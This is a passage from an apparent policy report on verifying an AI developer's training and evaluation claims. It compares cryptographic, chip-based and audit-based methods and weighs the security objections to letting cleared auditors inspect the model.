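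These times do not cover a complete proof for a whole model, and frontier models can be far larger. The proof also shows nothing about how the developer trained the model, so auditors could use it to confirm the agency's accuracy figure on their questions but not to check whether the agency had used forbidden data.

Proving the training itself is much harder. Baker and colleagues report an estimate that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a design that they think would add only 2 to 10 per cent to the developer's costs. It would combine commitments, recordings of the traffic between computers, and proofs about randomly chosen steps. They expect a working demonstration to take about three years and list 13 problems to solve first. The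 design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many of the largest now do.

| Method | What it proves | What it assumes | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes deposited during training | Nobody has changed the record since | The record was true when the agency made it | Standard cryptography |
| Random snapshots on chips | Which weights a chip held at a given moment | Nobody has tampered with the chip unnoticed | A design |
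| Repeating random segments | Most of the run happened as recorded | Auditors choose after the commitment and have suitable computers | Experiments on small and medium-sized models |
| Looking for signs of recent training | The model trained on most of the declared data | The auditors can see the data and checkpoints | Experiments on models of up to about a billion parameters |
| Fingerprints at every step | Undeclared data is unlikely above a certain amount | The trainer cannot forge the recording software | Experiments on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
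| Testing in an enclave | The model's overall score | The chip maker and the computer's owner do not conspire | A pilot with one commercial model |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | A committed model earned the score | The cryptography is sound and the proof covers the whole model | Timings for the main operations, up to 13 billion parameters |

### Security objections and replies

A security officer's strongest objection is that the model may contain many of the agency's secrets in one file, which a thief could query for years. This is a good reason always to keep the weights on site, where auditors can do everything in the evidence table. The agency's own engineers and analysts already use the model, so a dozen cleared auditors would add only slightly to the number of people with access.

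Auditors' tools may also pose a security risk. A program that inspects a model's internals could contain hostile code, and a device that records network traffic could be used for spying. The agency should therefore be able to examine every tool in advance and keep the test machines off any outside network. If it rejects a tool, it should have to give a reason that the appeal body can review.

Keeping evidence gives a spy more to steal. By Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures, one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model is about 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy for each of 10,000 segments would fill 8,100 terabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the amount stored by drawing the sample at regular intervals during training. The scientist then keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest. The agency could do the same, but auditors could not return to a deleted segment if they became suspicious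 later.

Even test scores can reveal what the agency knows. If outsiders could run unlimited tests and see every result, they could work out its knowledge one topic at a time. Limiting the number of tests and publishing only broad results would reduce this risk. Cleared auditors could still see the detailed results, and Congress could receive them in a classified report.

Technical checks are not ready to replace letting auditors in, though some officials may propose this. Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get round chip-based and network-based methods until researchers make substantial progress, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some assurance with little preparation. In a 2026 audit, people with security clearance and the right to choose what they examine would provide most of the evidence, and hashes would make it harder for the agency to rewrite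 its records.

The agency has to start depositing hashes before training begins. If the auditors arrive after the run and find no deposited hashes, they can still test the model, interview staff and read the surviving logs, but they would struggle to tell a complete log from one that someone had edited beforehand. Congress could prevent this for the successor by making the deposits a condition of funding.
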